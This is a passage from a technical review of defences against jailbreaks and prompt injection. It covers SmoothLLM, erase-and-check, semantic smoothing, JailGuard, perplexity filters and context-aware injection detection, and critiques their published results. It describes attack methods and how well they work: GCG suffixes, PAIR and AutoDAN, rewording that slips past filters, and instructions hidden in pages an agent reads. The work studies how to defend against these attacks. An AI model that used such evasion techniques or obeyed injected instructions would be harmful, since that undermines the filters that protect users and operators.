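To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack succeeds unless at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Their average attack prompt for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes are enough to break the suffix, α is about 0.78 and the vote succeeds 99% of the time. If twelve are needed, α is about 0.09 and the vote almost never succeeds. The guarantee covers only suffixes that fit this all-or-nothing assumption, which is a simplification.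 *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate instead.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna, another open model, and 51% of those to Llama 2. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Even two copies reduced the rate on Vicuna to 13.9%, partly because a tie counts as safe, so the attack has to succeed on both.

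Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, and random character edits are not differentiable, so they ran it against a differentiable approximation of the defence and then tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. The test is limited because the search depended on how closely the approximation matched the defence.

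The results for PAIR's readable prompts are weaker and less consistent. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. But a later paper that Robey co-wrote, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), found that SmoothLLM reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 only from 92% to 60%. Each team generated its own attack prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

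SmoothLLM generates N answers for every prompt, and its edits also damage ordinary requests. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss by returning the model's answer to the unedited prompt whenever the vote is "safe". As described, this variant would also return the harmful answer to an attacked prompt if the edits blocked the attack in enough copies to make the vote "safe", so the published description probably omits a step.

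The judge is another weak point. Some judges only check for refusal phrases, so they give an ordinary helpful answer the same label as a harmful one. Judges can also make the defence look worse than it is. When the edits were heavy, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several judges are known to count such replies as successful jailbreaks. A defender whose judge can detect harmful content could apply that judge to the answer to the original prompt and skip the copies.

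### Erase-and-check: a safety filter on shortened copies

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence that does not depend on suffixes being fragile. It runs a safety filter, which is a classifier for harmful requests, on the full prompt and on versions with the last token deleted, the last two deleted, and so on up to a limit d. It flags the prompt if the filter finds any version harmful.

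If the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened copies is the original request. The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the method's accuracy under any such attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, this bound was 92% on 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test set. Without the shortened copies, a version of GCG reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

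Flagging a prompt after a single harmful verdict is safer than voting, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, the hypothetical question "How do I shoot a wedding in low light?" is harmless, but erasing its last four words leaves "How do I shoot a", which a classifier could mistake for a harmful prompt. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. When they erased up to 30 tokens from the end, the method passed over 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the classifier and over 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these harmless prompts, so real messages may cause more false alarms.

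The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add text elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens:

| Added text that the guarantee covers | Versions to check |
|---|---:|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | about 167,000 |

Allowing for six scattered tokens took Kumar and colleagues 28 seconds per prompt, even with DistilBERT and their own test prompts. They therefore also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened copies in the simplest case, where the attacker adds text only at the end. This detected over 90% of the GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but without the guarantee.

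The guarantee holds only if the original request appears word for word inside the attacked prompt. If the attacker has reworded the request, deleting text cannot recover it, and the filter has to recognise the new wording by itself.

### Semantic smoothing: rewrites that keep the meaning

Ji and colleagues kept SmoothLLM's vote but replaced the random edits with rewrites that a language model makes on request. There are seven kinds:

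- correcting the spelling and grammar
- putting every verb in the past tense
- replacing verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translating the prompt into another language, in their tests French
- summarising it
- paraphrasing it
- reformatting it with headings and lists

The best kind of rewriting depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling alters most of a GCG suffix but has little effect on a well-written PAIR prompt. A summary may drop the fictional story that PAIR has built around a request, but it can also drop details from an ordinary request. Even a small change can damage an instruction, as when changing to the past tense turned a request for a film review into "Wrote a detailed review".

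Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. They rewarded it when the language model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. The trained network mostly chose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and changes of tense for harmless prompts. In effect, it had learned to tell the two apart, so part of the defence's success comes from detecting attacks.

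The next table gives percentages for Vicuna. Static attacks were designed against the undefended model, while adaptive attacks queried the defended one. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to harmless prompts over those of an older model. Each attack was tried on only 50 harmful requests, so a difference of two percentage points in an attack's results represents one request.

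| Defence | GCG, static | PAIR, static | AutoDAN, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Harmless prompts, answer preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 90 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0 | 46 | 56 | 48 | 56 | 58.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 28 | 60 | 62.8 |
| Model screens its own answer | 4 | 30 | 30 | 44 | 70 | 68.4 |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20 | 36 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 72.2 |
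| Paraphrases and a vote | 12 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 66 | 76.0 |
| Summaries and a vote | 4 | 28 | 28 | 38 | 46 | 63.1 |
| Learned choice of rewrites | 2 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 84.4 |

The learned choice has by far the best balance, losing only 2.5 points on harmless prompts. Its training data included GCG and PAIR attacks, so AutoDAN is a fairer test, and AutoDAN still succeeded on 42% of requests when it could query the defended model. Paraphrasing did little against adaptive attacks, with or without a vote, although it seems the most natural choice against a reworded attack. Having the model screen its own answer worked better than SmoothLLM against the static PAIR and AutoDAN prompts and did less harm to performance on ordinary prompts.

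An analysis of GCG suggests why paraphrasing works better on nonsense suffixes than on PAIR prompts, which are already in plain words. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the suffix in 17 and, in the other 83, turned it into a readable instruction, such as a request to answer in verse or in the format of a software test. People who saw one of the model's original answers and two paraphrased prompts picked the matching prompt 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The suffixes apparently had meaning for the model, and paraphrasing probably helps by putting that meaning into plain words, which the model is more likely to refuse.

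Using a second model to rewrite prompts also brings a new risk, because that model has to read the attack too. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most jailbreak defences of this type rely on another language model, which adds cost and may itself need protection. Ji and colleagues have the target model make the rewrites, which removes the need for a second model but makes the defence depend on the target model's quality.

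### JailGuard: comparing the answers

SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing repair the response without measuring how much the responses to altered copies of the prompt disagree. In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use that disagreement to detect attacks, which makes their method the most similar to the consistency test. They expect small changes to break an attack in some copies but not others, so the model should give very different answers.

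JailGuard makes eight altered copies by default, using changes such as random deletions, added punctuation, synonyms, and translation into another language and back. It then works as follows:

1. Get the model's response to each copy and convert it into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of responses.
3. Divide each response's similarities by their sum, so that they form a list that adds up to one.
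4. Compare every two lists with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dong and colleagues used to compare two classifiers' probabilities.
5. Flag the prompt if any divergence reaches a threshold, which is 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5.

Suppose the model receives three copies, gives the same helpful answer twice and refuses once. The refusal has a similarity of 0.2 to each helpful answer. The normalized similarities are then (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) for each helpful answer and (0.14, 0.14, 0.71) for the refusal. The largest divergence is 1.14, far above the threshold. If all three answers had similarities of 0.95 to one another, the divergence would be about 0.001.

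If the model refuses every copy of a prompt, its answers are similar and the divergence is low, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags the prompt when all the responses contain refusal phrases. It has no such rule for an attack that succeeds in every copy. The harmful answers would also be similar, and JailGuard would pass the prompt, so it is likely to miss the attacks that are most robust to rewriting.

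JailGuard can also detect prompt injection, because it compares answers of any kind. Zhang and colleagues describe a spam filter built on a language model, where a fraudster adds an instruction to a lottery scam so that the filter answers "Not spam". A judge that looks for harmful content or a refusal would miss this attack, because the answer contains neither. However, the altered copies may get different answers, which JailGuard can detect.

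JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs correctly, about 12 percentage points more than the next best method. It passed over 80% of harmless inputs, so it may have flagged nearly one in five, which is too many for a general chatbot. Some of these errors may come from open-ended requests, since a model asked for a poem several times can write quite different poems without any attack. Zhang and colleagues chose the mix of alterations and the threshold using data on the 15 kinds of attack in their collection, which covers text and images. They warn that performance may drop on unseen attacks.

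### Perplexity filtering, a check without a transformation

A defender can also look for nonsense suffixes directly, without altering the prompt. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter flags prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold, and some versions also use the prompt's length. Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

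Robey and colleagues found that this simple filter and SmoothLLM both reduced GCG's success rate to near zero, though the filter needs only one pass over the prompt. Against PAIR, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate by 60% on average, compared with 32% for the filter. AutoDAN can avoid the filter by generating natural-looking text. GCG is therefore a poor test of whether a transformation is worth the extra computation.

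### An audit with fluent prompts

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited these defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*, published in August 2026. They gathered 100 fluent jailbreaks, including role play and hypothetical scenarios, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and three people checked a sample of its labels. Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues recorded how they expected each defence to perform if its main assumption failed. For SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing, they predicted attack success rates at or above the undefended level, because the attack lies in the meaning of the whole prompt and survives both small edits and faithful rewrites.

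The audit has 13,800 records, but 6,000 of them come from a separate test of a monitor for longer conversations. Many of the others repeat the same 100 prompts at different settings. The table shows the attack success rates in percent for four of the models and the mean for all six. The other two, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6, stayed at 0%, except that OLMo reached 1% under erase-and-check. (Self-denoising is the smoothing method that masks words and has the model fill the gaps.)

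| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | Mean of six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 13.33 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 4 | 0 | 15.17 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 16.00 |
| Self-denoising | 36 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 10.66 |
| Erase-and-check | 20 | 43 | 11 | 4 | 13.16 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 1.2 | 5 | 11.53 |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no defence consistently protects against such prompts and that some defences make models less safe. Their results support the first conclusion much better than the second.

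The perplexity filter never fired in 3,000 records, at any of five thresholds, as they had predicted for fluent text. It therefore could not have changed the models' answers, yet the success rate on Phi-4 was 11% with the filter and 24% without it. On Gemma, the rate rose from 0% to 5%. These differences must come from something else, most likely randomness in the models' answers or some other change between the runs.

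The results for DeepSeek also seem to vary between runs. A rate of 1.2% is 6 successes in 500 records, which cover 100 prompts at five thresholds. If every prompt had the same outcome at all five thresholds, the number of successes would be a multiple of five. At least one prompt must therefore have succeeded at some thresholds and failed at others, even though the filter did nothing at any of them.

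However, the audit mentions another 803 records that "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic", which might mean a second part of the filter blocked them. That could explain the drop on Phi-4, but not the rise on Gemma.

In the audit, Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal. But the 14-point rise is close to the 13-point difference they measured with the perplexity filter, which did nothing. Their two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise and about 0.02 for the filter's difference. Since the test also finds an effect where the defence did nothing, it is weak evidence that SmoothLLM did harm. They also made 30 such tests without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

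Four of the six models refused every prompt when undefended, so any variation in their results could only make a defence look harmful. These models account for seven of the 11 cases in which a defence appeared to raise the attack success rate. In one of the seven, DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, which can only block prompts and so cannot make a model comply more often.

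The erase-and-check results also raise doubts about the implementation. The mean success rate was exactly 13.16% whether the defence erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Because the results vary so much elsewhere, the three identical figures suggest that Pratap and colleagues may have counted one set of responses three times. They interpret the figures as confirmation that the harmful content is spread throughout the text. They also list 91 successful jailbreaks among records in which every shortened copy was unsafe. The defence should have caught all of these, because the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues flags a prompt if even one copy is unsafe.

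The averages over all six models are weak evidence of which defence is better. The averages for SmoothLLM, semantic smoothing and self-denoising differ from the undefended average by 1.8 to 2.7 points, and the average for the idle filter differs by 1.8. None of these differences is statistically significant if each record is treated as independent. The largest single change, self-denoising's reduction from 56% to 28% on Granite, is twice the idle filter's largest difference and is less likely to be due to chance. But on Phi-4 the figure was 12 points higher with self-denoising, and 43 of the method's 600 runs ended in errors.

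On Phi-4 and Granite together, the only two models with room to improve, the prompts succeeded 40% of the time without a defence. They succeeded 43.5% of the time with SmoothLLM, 47.3% with semantic smoothing, 32% with self-denoising, and 31.5% with both erase-and-check and the idle filter. None of these reductions is close to the original result on GCG suffixes, where SmoothLLM reduced success from 98% to below 1%. The audit is good evidence that these defences do not stop fluent jailbreaks, but it cannot show whether any of them changes the success rate by five or ten points in either direction. Repeating the undefended runs several times would show how large a difference must be to exceed chance variation.

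The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until it passes the defence would probably succeed more often, as PAIR and AutoDAN did in Ji and colleagues' tests.

### Paraphrasing before detecting AI-written text

Rewriting fails against fluent jailbreaks because the attack survives it, and it can also fail by removing the evidence the classifier needs. In October 2026, Shill and Nandi tested paraphrasing as a defence for detectors of AI-written text. An attacker can adjust a document to get past a detector but cannot control how someone else's program will paraphrase it, so a detector that scores the paraphrases might be harder to fool.

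They took 100 human and 100 machine-written documents, made five paraphrases of each, and scored these with Fast-DetectGPT. This detector estimates how much less probable a text would become, according to a language model, if a few of its words changed. Machine-written text usually gets a higher score. The results were:

| | Original documents | Paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean score, machine-written | 4.56 | −0.50 |
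| Mean score, human | −0.24 | −1.68 |
| Gap between the means | 4.80 | 1.18 |
| AUROC (1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The AUROC fell further, from 0.96 to 0.77, on machine-written documents that an attacker had already paraphrased. The AUROC of a simpler detector, which uses only the text's probability, fell from 0.86 to 0.63 on the unattacked documents.

The paraphrases kept much of the documents' meaning but replaced the word choices that reveal who wrote them. Shill and Nandi conclude that a paraphraser's output reflects the paraphraser more than the original author. In their other tests, cleaning up characters avoided this problem because it left word choice alone, and it restored most of the detectors' performance.

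A transformation therefore has to preserve the signal the classifier uses, which depends on the task, as well as the meaning. A spam filter can probably still detect an offer of easy money in a paraphrase, but a toxicity filter may miss an insult that the paraphraser has turned into polite criticism. A defender can check this before any attack by running clean, labelled messages through the transformation and measuring how much accuracy the classifier loses.

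## Attackers who reword a message and keep its intent

Before sending a message, an attacker can reword whole sentences or the entire text, which can remove the evidence a classifier needs. The result can be fluent, correctly spelled and free of rare words, so normalization and frequency-based substitution have nothing to undo. The classifier's prediction can also stay the same when the input is transformed, so the consistency test may miss the attack.

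### Confident mistakes pass the test

Suppose a forum bans advertising and uses a classifier to compute the probability that a post is an advertisement. The forum removes posts that score above 0.5. To catch disguised advertisements, it also paraphrases each remaining post, classifies the paraphrase, and flags the post if the score changes by more than 0.2. A tea seller tries two disguises. One swaps a few words of the advertisement, and the other retells the offer as a happy customer's story that mentions the shop and its discount. The scores below are invented:

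| Post | Score | Score after paraphrasing | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain advertisement | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Advertisement with a few words swapped | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Advertisement retold as a customer's story | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Genuine post by a customer | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The paraphrase undoes some of the word swaps, so the post's score jumps and the forum flags it. But a post written as a story remains a story after paraphrasing, so its score stays low and the forum lets it through along with the genuine post. Fluent jailbreaks got past the prompt defences in the August 2026 audit for much the same reason.

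A consistency test measures how easily the classifier's output changes, which depends largely on how far the text lies from the decision boundary. It can't show which side of the boundary the text belongs on. Synonym substitution attacks often stop close to the boundary, where the test works, but the test misses a rewrite that lies well inside the region the classifier labels harmless.

The conversion from logits to probabilities makes such a rewrite even harder to detect. With two categories, the probability p depends only on the margin m between the two logits:

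p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A small shift Δm in the margin changes p by about p(1 − p)·Δm. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.038 at p = 0.04. If a paraphrase raises the margin by 1, a post that scored 0.44 rises to 0.68, which is enough to flag it, while a post that scored 0.04 rises only to 0.10. Changing the story's label would take a shift of almost 3.2. A defender can avoid this compression by comparing logits, but a faithful paraphrase of the story may barely change the logits either.

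Attackers can also produce confident mistakes without rewording anything. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used GCG, which appends a suffix of apparent nonsense to a request, to attack a harmful-prompt filter built on DeBERTa. In one set of successful attacks, the prompts that kept their full suffix scored about 0.01 for harmfulness. A monitor for changes in the distribution of the filter's scores missed these attacks in 38 of 40 runs.

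Rewording does not always lower the score that far. In a separate test by Leong, the only reworded prompt that got past the filter scored 0.47, just under the limit of 0.5, so a consistency test would have had a reasonable chance of catching it. The argument about distance therefore shows what a successful rewording attack can achieve, but how often attackers achieve it has to be measured.

### Checking that the intent survived

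A reworded message is a successful attack only if it still says or does what the attacker wanted. Researchers check this by computing a similarity score, asking people, or testing whether the message still achieves its purpose.

The usual similarity score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. It is fast enough to compute at every step of a search, so attacks such as TextFooler use it to limit how far the reworded text can drift from the original. But the score also reflects topic and wording. "This tea is worth the money" and "This tea isn't worth the money" are likely to score as similar even though they disagree. A seller's advertisement and a customer's story may score as less similar, even though both promote the same tea.

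Human readers are a better standard, and their judgments have cast doubt on many published attacks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four linguistic constraints for adversarial examples, including preserved meaning and correct grammar, and used them to evaluate two leading synonym substitution attacks. The attacks often changed the meaning, and 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. Human surveys showed that preserving the meaning required much higher minimum similarities, both between the swapped words and between the original and altered sentences. When the researchers raised these minimums accordingly, the attack success rate fell by over 70 percentage points.

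*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also finds that four widely used methods for generating substitutes produce a large fraction of words that are ungrammatical in the sentence or change its meaning. Methods that use WordNet ignore differences between the senses of a word, which is how "sweet" became "odoriferous" in the earlier film review.

These findings agree with the human judgments Hauser and colleagues collected and cast the same doubt on the detectors' published scores. But they do not show that attackers who preserve meaning must fail. Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on attacks that swap one word at a time, which have few good substitutes for each word, while an attacker who rewrites the whole message has many more options.

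A strict similarity limit is also the wrong test for rewording. It would exclude the customer's story for being too unlike the advertisement, although the seller cares only about selling tea. A researcher can instead measure whether the message achieves its purpose. A jailbreak succeeds if the language model gives a harmful answer, and a prompt injection succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's instruction.

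This measure is closest to what the attacker cares about, but its result depends on which model receives the message. A weak model may comply with a request that a stronger one refuses. The program that judges the answers can also make mistakes. The measure is hard to apply to text that doesn't request anything, such as an insult or a film review, so researchers still need human readers to judge such text.

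### Success rates against harmful-prompt filters

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, tested rewording against five filters for image generators, including their own, HyPE. HyPE learns only from harmless prompts. It converts each prompt into a point in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to hierarchies, and flags the prompt if the point lies too far from a fixed centre. The researchers ran the attack, StyleAttack, separately against each filter. It uses a language model to paraphrase part of the prompt in a different style, guided by the filter's predictions.

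The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each filter classified as harmless. NSFW56K consists of machine-written descriptions of explicit images, and the I2P subset has 340 sexual or violent prompts. The 40% and 60% column headings give the proportion of each prompt that the attack paraphrased.

| Filter | NSFW56K, no attack | NSFW56K, 40% | NSFW56K, 60% | I2P, no attack | I2P, 40% | I2P, 60% |
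|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HyPE | 1 | 27 | 32 | 34 | 51 | 65 |
| NSFW-Classifier | 5 | 82 | 85 | 35 | 72 | 81 |
| DiffGuard | 11 | 92 | 92 | 72 | 92 | 93 |
| Latent Guard | 48 | 94 | 97 | 65 | 95 | 97 |
| Detoxify | 66 | 91 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The columns without an attack matter because some filters were already failing. Detoxify missed 100% of the reworded prompts on I2P, but it had already missed 97% of the originals, so the result is weak evidence of what rewording does. The effect is much clearer for NSFW-Classifier on NSFW56K, where misses rose from 5% to 82%. HyPE held up best, but its misses on NSFW56K still rose from 1% to 27%.

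HyPE's advantage was smaller on ViSU, a collection of paired harmful and harmless prompts. With 40% of the prompt paraphrased, HyPE caught 67% of the harmful prompts and NSFW-Classifier caught 65%. But HyPE raised fewer false alarms. Of the prompts it flagged, 97% were harmful, compared with 65% for NSFW-Classifier.

These success rates may overstate the threat because Maljkovic and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the filter classifies the paraphrase as harmless. StyleAttack is meant to preserve meaning, but if a paraphrase lost the harmful content, the filter would be right to pass it and the attack would still count as a success.

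Leong found rewording far less effective than GCG against the DeBERTa filter. GCG changed the verdict from harmful to harmless on 47 of 100 prompts. To test rewording, GPT-5.1 paraphrased 30 harmful prompts over 20 rounds each, using the filter's score as feedback. It got one prompt past the filter, a rate of 3.3%, though with so few prompts the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%. Jailbreaks based on fixed templates succeeded 1% of the time.

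The gap between 3.3% and 47% is too large to be chance, but the two attackers had different information. The rewriter received only a score, while GCG could calculate which changes would lower it. Leong also gave the rewriter a smaller budget than the original PAIR attack uses. The result therefore shows only that a well-trained filter can resist one fairly limited rewriter. The results for image-generator filters are a further reason not to conclude that filters in general resist rewording.

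Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors in *GuardrailAgent* and found that attacks that vary their wording are also harder to detect than attacks built on templates. Their system, GuardrailAgent, checks a prompt against a library of about 2,400 known jailbreaks and then against summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak methods. If the prompt passes, the system compares the model's answer with known harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of attacks on Vicuna that each system detected. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to refine a prompt repeatedly.

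| Detector | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard | 100.0 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 50.6 | 49.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 55.6 |
| GuardrailAgent | 100.0 | 76.9 | 82.5 |

AutoDAN prompts are worded differently but give much the same role-play instruction, so a detector with a few examples can recognise the rest. PAIR and TAP produce more varied prompts. GuardrailAgent can add attacks it missed to its library. Chang and colleagues found that adding a small number of examples brought detection of AutoDAN close to 100%, but detection of PAIR and TAP remained much weaker.

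### When evasion weakens the attack

An advertisement for a tea shop can be disguised so well that it passes the filter but sells nothing, because no reader notices the shop. If evading a filter usually makes a message this ineffective, the filter is useful even when attackers can get past it.

Chang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They took 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, and had GPT-4o-mini substitute synonyms until each prompt no longer resembled the library of known jailbreaks or the limit of 20 rounds ran out. The edits were therefore less drastic than a full rewrite. The results were:

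| Stage | Reworded prompts | Original prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed the library comparison | 232 (16.1%) | Not reported |
| Passed the whole input check | 48 (3.3%) | about 99 (6.9%) |
| Produced a jailbreak | 20 (1.4%) | about 71 (4.9%) |

Rewording thus reduced the number of successful jailbreaks by more than two-thirds. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt less like known jailbreaks may also remove the features that make jailbreaks work. The table gives this some support, since about 71% of the original prompts that passed the input check succeeded, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. However, different prompts may have passed in each case, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewording.

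A sensible attacker would also avoid most of this loss by trying the reworded prompt only where the original fails. The success rate then cannot fall below the original 4.9%. The search also targeted only the library comparison, and the check against research summaries then stopped 184 of the 232 prompts that got past it. An attacker who took both checks into account might have done better.

Maljkovic and colleagues report a similar trade-off for an attacker who knows exactly how HyPE works. The attacker alters a prompt to move it into the region HyPE classifies as harmless while keeping its meaning close to a harmful target. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the attack prioritizes evasion. HyPE caught 97% of the prompts at a weight of 0.1, 80% at 0.3, 35% at 0.5 and 12% at 1. The researchers argue that the prompts evade detection only by losing most of their harmful intent, and they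 show generated images that become less harmful as the weight rises.

They support this claim with examples instead of a measurement. In another experiment they used an automatic detector to count nudity in generated images, and using it here would have shown how much harm remained at each weight. This measurement matters most for the middle weights. If half of the prompts still produced harmful images at a weight of 0.5, catching 35% of them would be a serious failure. The altered prompts are also barely readable, so the result may not apply to fluent rewording.

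More evidence comes from tests on AI agents, which are language models that act for a user by reading emails or web pages and operating other software. An attacker can hide an instruction in a page that the agent will read. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared a fixed template for such instructions with an adaptive attack, in which a language model rewrites the instruction using feedback from earlier attempts. The tests used GPT-4o-mini as the agent on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn.

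Without any defence, the template succeeded in 59.6% of cases on AgentDojo and 50.0% on AgentDyn, while the rewritten instructions succeeded in 52.5% and 35.1%. This suggests that rewording can weaken an attack even when there is no filter to evade, though the rewriting model had only six rounds and a longer search might have closed the gap.

How much disguising a message reduces its effect probably depends on the recipient. If the recipient is much better than the filter at interpreting indirect requests, the attacker can use wording that only the recipient can interpret. This makes a small filter in front of a capable language model vulnerable.

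### Training on paraphrases

A defender can respond by training the filter on reworded attacks. Liu and colleagues did this with context-aware detection (CAD), a classifier that checks every sentence an agent is about to read and removes the suspicious ones. CAD represents the jth sentence of a text s, read in response to a user's request q, with two vectors:

- φ(sⱼ), the embedding of the sentence alone
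- φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ), the change in the embedding of the request and text when the sentence is present

The second vector resembles the signal used by detectors that mask a word and measure the effect. But here a trained classifier classifies the change, so a large change isn't automatically suspicious. The context helps because an instruction to send money is normal after a request to pay a bill but not after a request to summarise a restaurant review.

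The next table compares CAD, before any training on paraphrases, with three other filters. It gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last two columns, the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | AgentDojo, template | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, template | AgentDyn, adaptive | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, tasks completed |
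|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 46.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 62.6 | 36.7 |
| DataFilter | 12.8 | 33.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 17.8 | 44.5 | 20.0 |
| CAD | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 57.6 | 36.7 |

PIGuard looked perfect on AgentDojo when the attacker could not reword the instruction, but more than a quarter of attacks succeeded once the attacker could. Rewording also removed most of DataFilter's benefit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and colleagues cite, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

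To train CAD on rewording, Liu and colleagues had a language model write up to 21 paraphrases of each malicious instruction in the training data. They then continued the training with a combined loss:

L = α · L(paraphrased attacks) + (1 − α) · L(original data)

A larger α gives the paraphrases more weight. The paraphrasing model had no information about the detector, so these texts were easier to produce than real adaptive attacks. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack and the percentage of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

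| Weight on paraphrases, α | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks succeeding | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks succeeding |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.005 | 57.1 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

On AgentDojo, a weight of 0.01 halved the success rate of attacks and lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by about seven percentage points. A weight of 0.05 stopped every attack but reduced task completion by about 16 points. On AgentDyn, a weight of 0.05 left the agent almost useless. The detector had probably learned to treat many ordinary instructions as attacks, since a fluently reworded attack can look much like a legitimate instruction.

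The smaller differences on AgentDyn are less certain. With no paraphrase training, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks when CAD's threshold was 0.5, 18.3% at 0.25, and 23.3% at 0.75. CAD removes fewer sentences at a higher threshold, which should help the agent, so the 36.7% was probably high by chance. Light training on paraphrases may therefore reduce task completion by less than the ten points shown in the table.

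The amount of useful work lost to paraphrase training also varies by task. Liu and colleagues found that the training greatly reduced attacks on banking tasks with almost no loss of useful work. On tasks involving GitHub, a site for sharing program code, the loss was much larger and the training gave little extra protection. They recommend choosing α separately for each use.

They also tried a method that needs less computation, adding small disturbances to the embeddings of malicious sentences instead of writing new text. At a weight of 0.05, the agent completed 44.0% of AgentDojo tasks and 2.1% of attacks succeeded, close to the results with paraphrases. This is surprising because a disturbed embedding may not correspond to any possible sentence. Much of the benefit may come from making the detector more likely to flag text in general, rather than from training it to recognize particular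 rewordings of an instruction.

### Cross-checking with a second model

A second classifier can catch a confident mistake that a consistency test misses, because its decision boundary is different from the first classifier's. In the forum example, the second classifier might give the disguised advertisement a score of 0.85 where the first gave it 0.04. The gap of 0.81 would flag the post even if the first score was stable. The check fails if both classifiers make the same mistake.

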